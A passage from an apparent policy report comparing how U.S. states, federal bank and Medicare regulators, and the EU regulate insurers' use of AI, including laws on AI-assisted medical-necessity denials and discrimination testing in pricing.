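So far there is little sign that these threats have stopped states from testing. The District published its balancing test nine months after the April order, and New York's letter remains in force. Colorado's test was delayed, but much of that delay came before the order.

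### What happened to Colorado's general law

The legislature postponed SB 24-205 from February to June 2026, then replaced it that spring, before it took effect, with SB 26-189. The new law relies mainly on notices, explanations of adverse decisions and human review instead of a general duty to prevent discrimination. The federal lawsuit only partly explains the change, because industry had opposed the original law from the start. Levy found that legislators in other states were also giving up broad rules on bias for narrower ones.

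The original law deemed an insurer to be in full compliance if SB 21-169 and the commissioner's rules applied to it. It extended this treatment to developers of AI systems that insurers used. Deferring to a specialist regulator makes sense when that regulator has rules in place, but Colorado's commissioner had no discrimination test for insurers to pass. An insurer could therefore have satisfied the general law by being subject to unfinished insurance rules, while an employer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent disparate impact in hiring.

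### Laws on medical-necessity denials

State legislatures moved much faster on the use of AI in utilization review, the process in which a health insurer decides whether a treatment is medically necessary before paying for it. In March 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna had used a computer system to reject more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. In November 2023, families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it had relied on an algorithm called nH Predict to cut off nursing care. The company denied that the tool made coverage decisions.

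California's SB 1120, signed in September 2024, was the first major state law on insurers' use of AI to review care. It allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny, delay or modify care because it isn't medically necessary. An insurer can use AI in the review, but the tool must use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not only data about groups. The tool must not discriminate, and regulators can inspect it. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, sponsored the bill.

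Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed related laws within nine months. Maryland's follows California's fairly closely. Nebraska's forbids insurers from using AI as the sole basis for a denial, while Texas bars automated systems from making an adverse determination even in part. Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial personally. Three of the four states have Republican legislatures, so the issue crossed party lines.

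California acted eighteen months after the Cigna report. The states took six or more years to respond to insurers' use of credit scores, and Colorado still has no test for life insurers more than five years after SB 21-169. One reason for the difference is that a patient knows when an insurer has refused to cover treatment and has a doctor who is likely to object, while a driver can't see that a proxy has raised their premium. Doctors also had an organized lobby and an interest in keeping treatment decisions for themselves.

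The rules were easier to write as well. Most states already required a clinician to make or review these denials, so legislators only had to say that a computer couldn't take the clinician's place. They didn't need to estimate anyone's race or choose a fairness metric. The laws also didn't conflict with the idea that prices should follow expected costs, a principle that divides regulators on underwriting.

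However, a rule about who decides can fail to prevent the problem that inspired it. Cigna's doctors signed the denials, so a law that requires a human signature would permit the same practice, although California's requirement to consider the individual patient gives a regulator something more to enforce. Texas's ban on automated denials wouldn't necessarily prohibit it either, if the company said that the software only sorted the claims.

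Federal law also limits how many people these statutes protect. They generally don't apply to plans in which the employer pays for workers' health care itself, and most workers with employer coverage are in such plans. They also don't apply to Medicare Advantage, the private version of the federal program for older people, where UnitedHealth had used nH Predict. A central regulator, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, acted there before any state did. In April 2023 it required these plans to judge medical necessity on each patient's circumstances, and in February 2024 it explained that an algorithm based on a larger data set couldn't replace that judgment.

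### Would a central regulator do better?

Medicare's regulator acted quickly, but it was applying a clear coverage rule to plans that the federal government pays. Banking and the European Union are closer comparisons for insurance pricing.

| | First action | Binding? | Who examines | Discrimination tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. bank guidance on models | 2000; joint guidance in 2011 | No | Federal bank examiners, with state examiners for some banks | None; lending laws cover discrimination separately |
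| EU AI Act | Proposed in 2021, in force in 2024; duties for life and health pricing start in December 2027 | Yes | Authorities in each member country | Checks of data for bias, with no set metric or threshold |
| European insurance authority's opinion | August 2025 | No | National insurance supervisors | Monitoring for fairness, with no set test |
| NAIC model bulletin | Principles in 2020, bulletin in 2023 | No | State insurance departments | Encouraged, with no set test |

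The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on checking models in 2000. In April 2011, it and the Federal Reserve issued a fuller version, usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. Banks were to keep an inventory of their models, document them, have people independent of the developers validate them, and subject them to "effective challenge," meaning criticism by experts with enough authority to force changes. Most of these ideas also appear in the NAIC's 2023 bulletin.

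The bank guidance was not legally binding, but it influenced large banks because federal examiners work with them all year. A bank that ignored a criticism of its models could expect the same examiners to raise it again. An insurance department that conducts a market examination every several years can't apply the same pressure, even if its guidance is identical.

Still, a review under SR 11-7 wouldn't have found a proxy. SR 11-7 defines model risk mainly as the harm to a bank from models that are wrong or misused, such as financial loss or damage to its reputation. An accurate model that charges one group more because of a proxy can pass. Federal bank examiners look for discrimination under separate lending laws, and they can use the data on applicants' race that Congress has required mortgage lenders to report since 1990. Those data also let Voicu compare estimated race with recorded race.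 No state has comparable records for car insurance.

Central control also means that one decision can end a practice nationwide. In July 2025, following the President's order on disparate impact, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact, and the change applied to every national bank at once. New York's insurance regulator can keep looking for it even if federal priorities change and Florida does nothing.

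In April 2026, the federal bank agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with a more flexible text, intended mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI. A few months later, the NAIC working group added agentic AI to its insurance examination questions. Those questions are optional and imperfect, but the states had begun to address agentic AI while the federal bank guidance excluded it.

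The European Union's AI Act classifies AI used for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance as high-risk. That category excludes car and home insurance, which are the subject of most of the American disputes. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document the system, allow for human oversight, and examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Insurers that use such systems for life or health pricing must first assess the effects on people's fundamental rights.

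European privacy law generally restricts the use of data on ethnicity, but the Act allows developers to process it under strict conditions when they need it to detect and correct bias. Most U.S. states still forbid insurers to collect data on race and make no such exception, which has held up American testing. The Act sets no limit on how large a gap may be and doesn't settle which controls an insurer may use. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 also suggest that the Act's definition of AI excludes certain uses of linear and logistic regression, so the Act could cover a proxy effect in a complex model but not the same effect in a GLM.

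These duties were to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, as the National Law Review reported in July. A major reason was that the technical standards explaining how companies should comply weren't ready. Colorado had a similar difficulty. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and Colorado enacted SB 21-169 a few months later. By December 2026 neither had put a working discrimination test for life insurers into effect.

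For other uses of AI, including car insurance, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) published an opinion in August 2025. It addresses national supervisors, not insurers, and explains how existing insurance law applies to AI without creating new requirements. Under the opinion, insurers should keep records, oversee their vendors, make reasonable efforts to remove bias from data, and monitor outcomes, all in proportion to the risk. Its substance is very close to that of the NAIC's bulletin, which came out twenty months earlier. EIOPA has to persuade national supervisors to follow the opinion, much as the NAIC has to persuade commissioners.

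The EU has been more decisive about the use of sex in insurance pricing than about algorithms. In the 2011 *Test-Achats* case, its highest court ended insurers' exemption from equal treatment of men and women, so from December 21, 2012, insurers in every member country had to charge both sexes the same for new policies. The Commission then said that insurers may still use a factor that correlates with sex if it is a real risk factor in its own right. They may use car engine size, for example, even if men tend to drive more powerful cars. Supervisors still have to decide which factors qualify, but they apply the same rule in every member country. American commissioners could not agree on a common rule for their bulletin.
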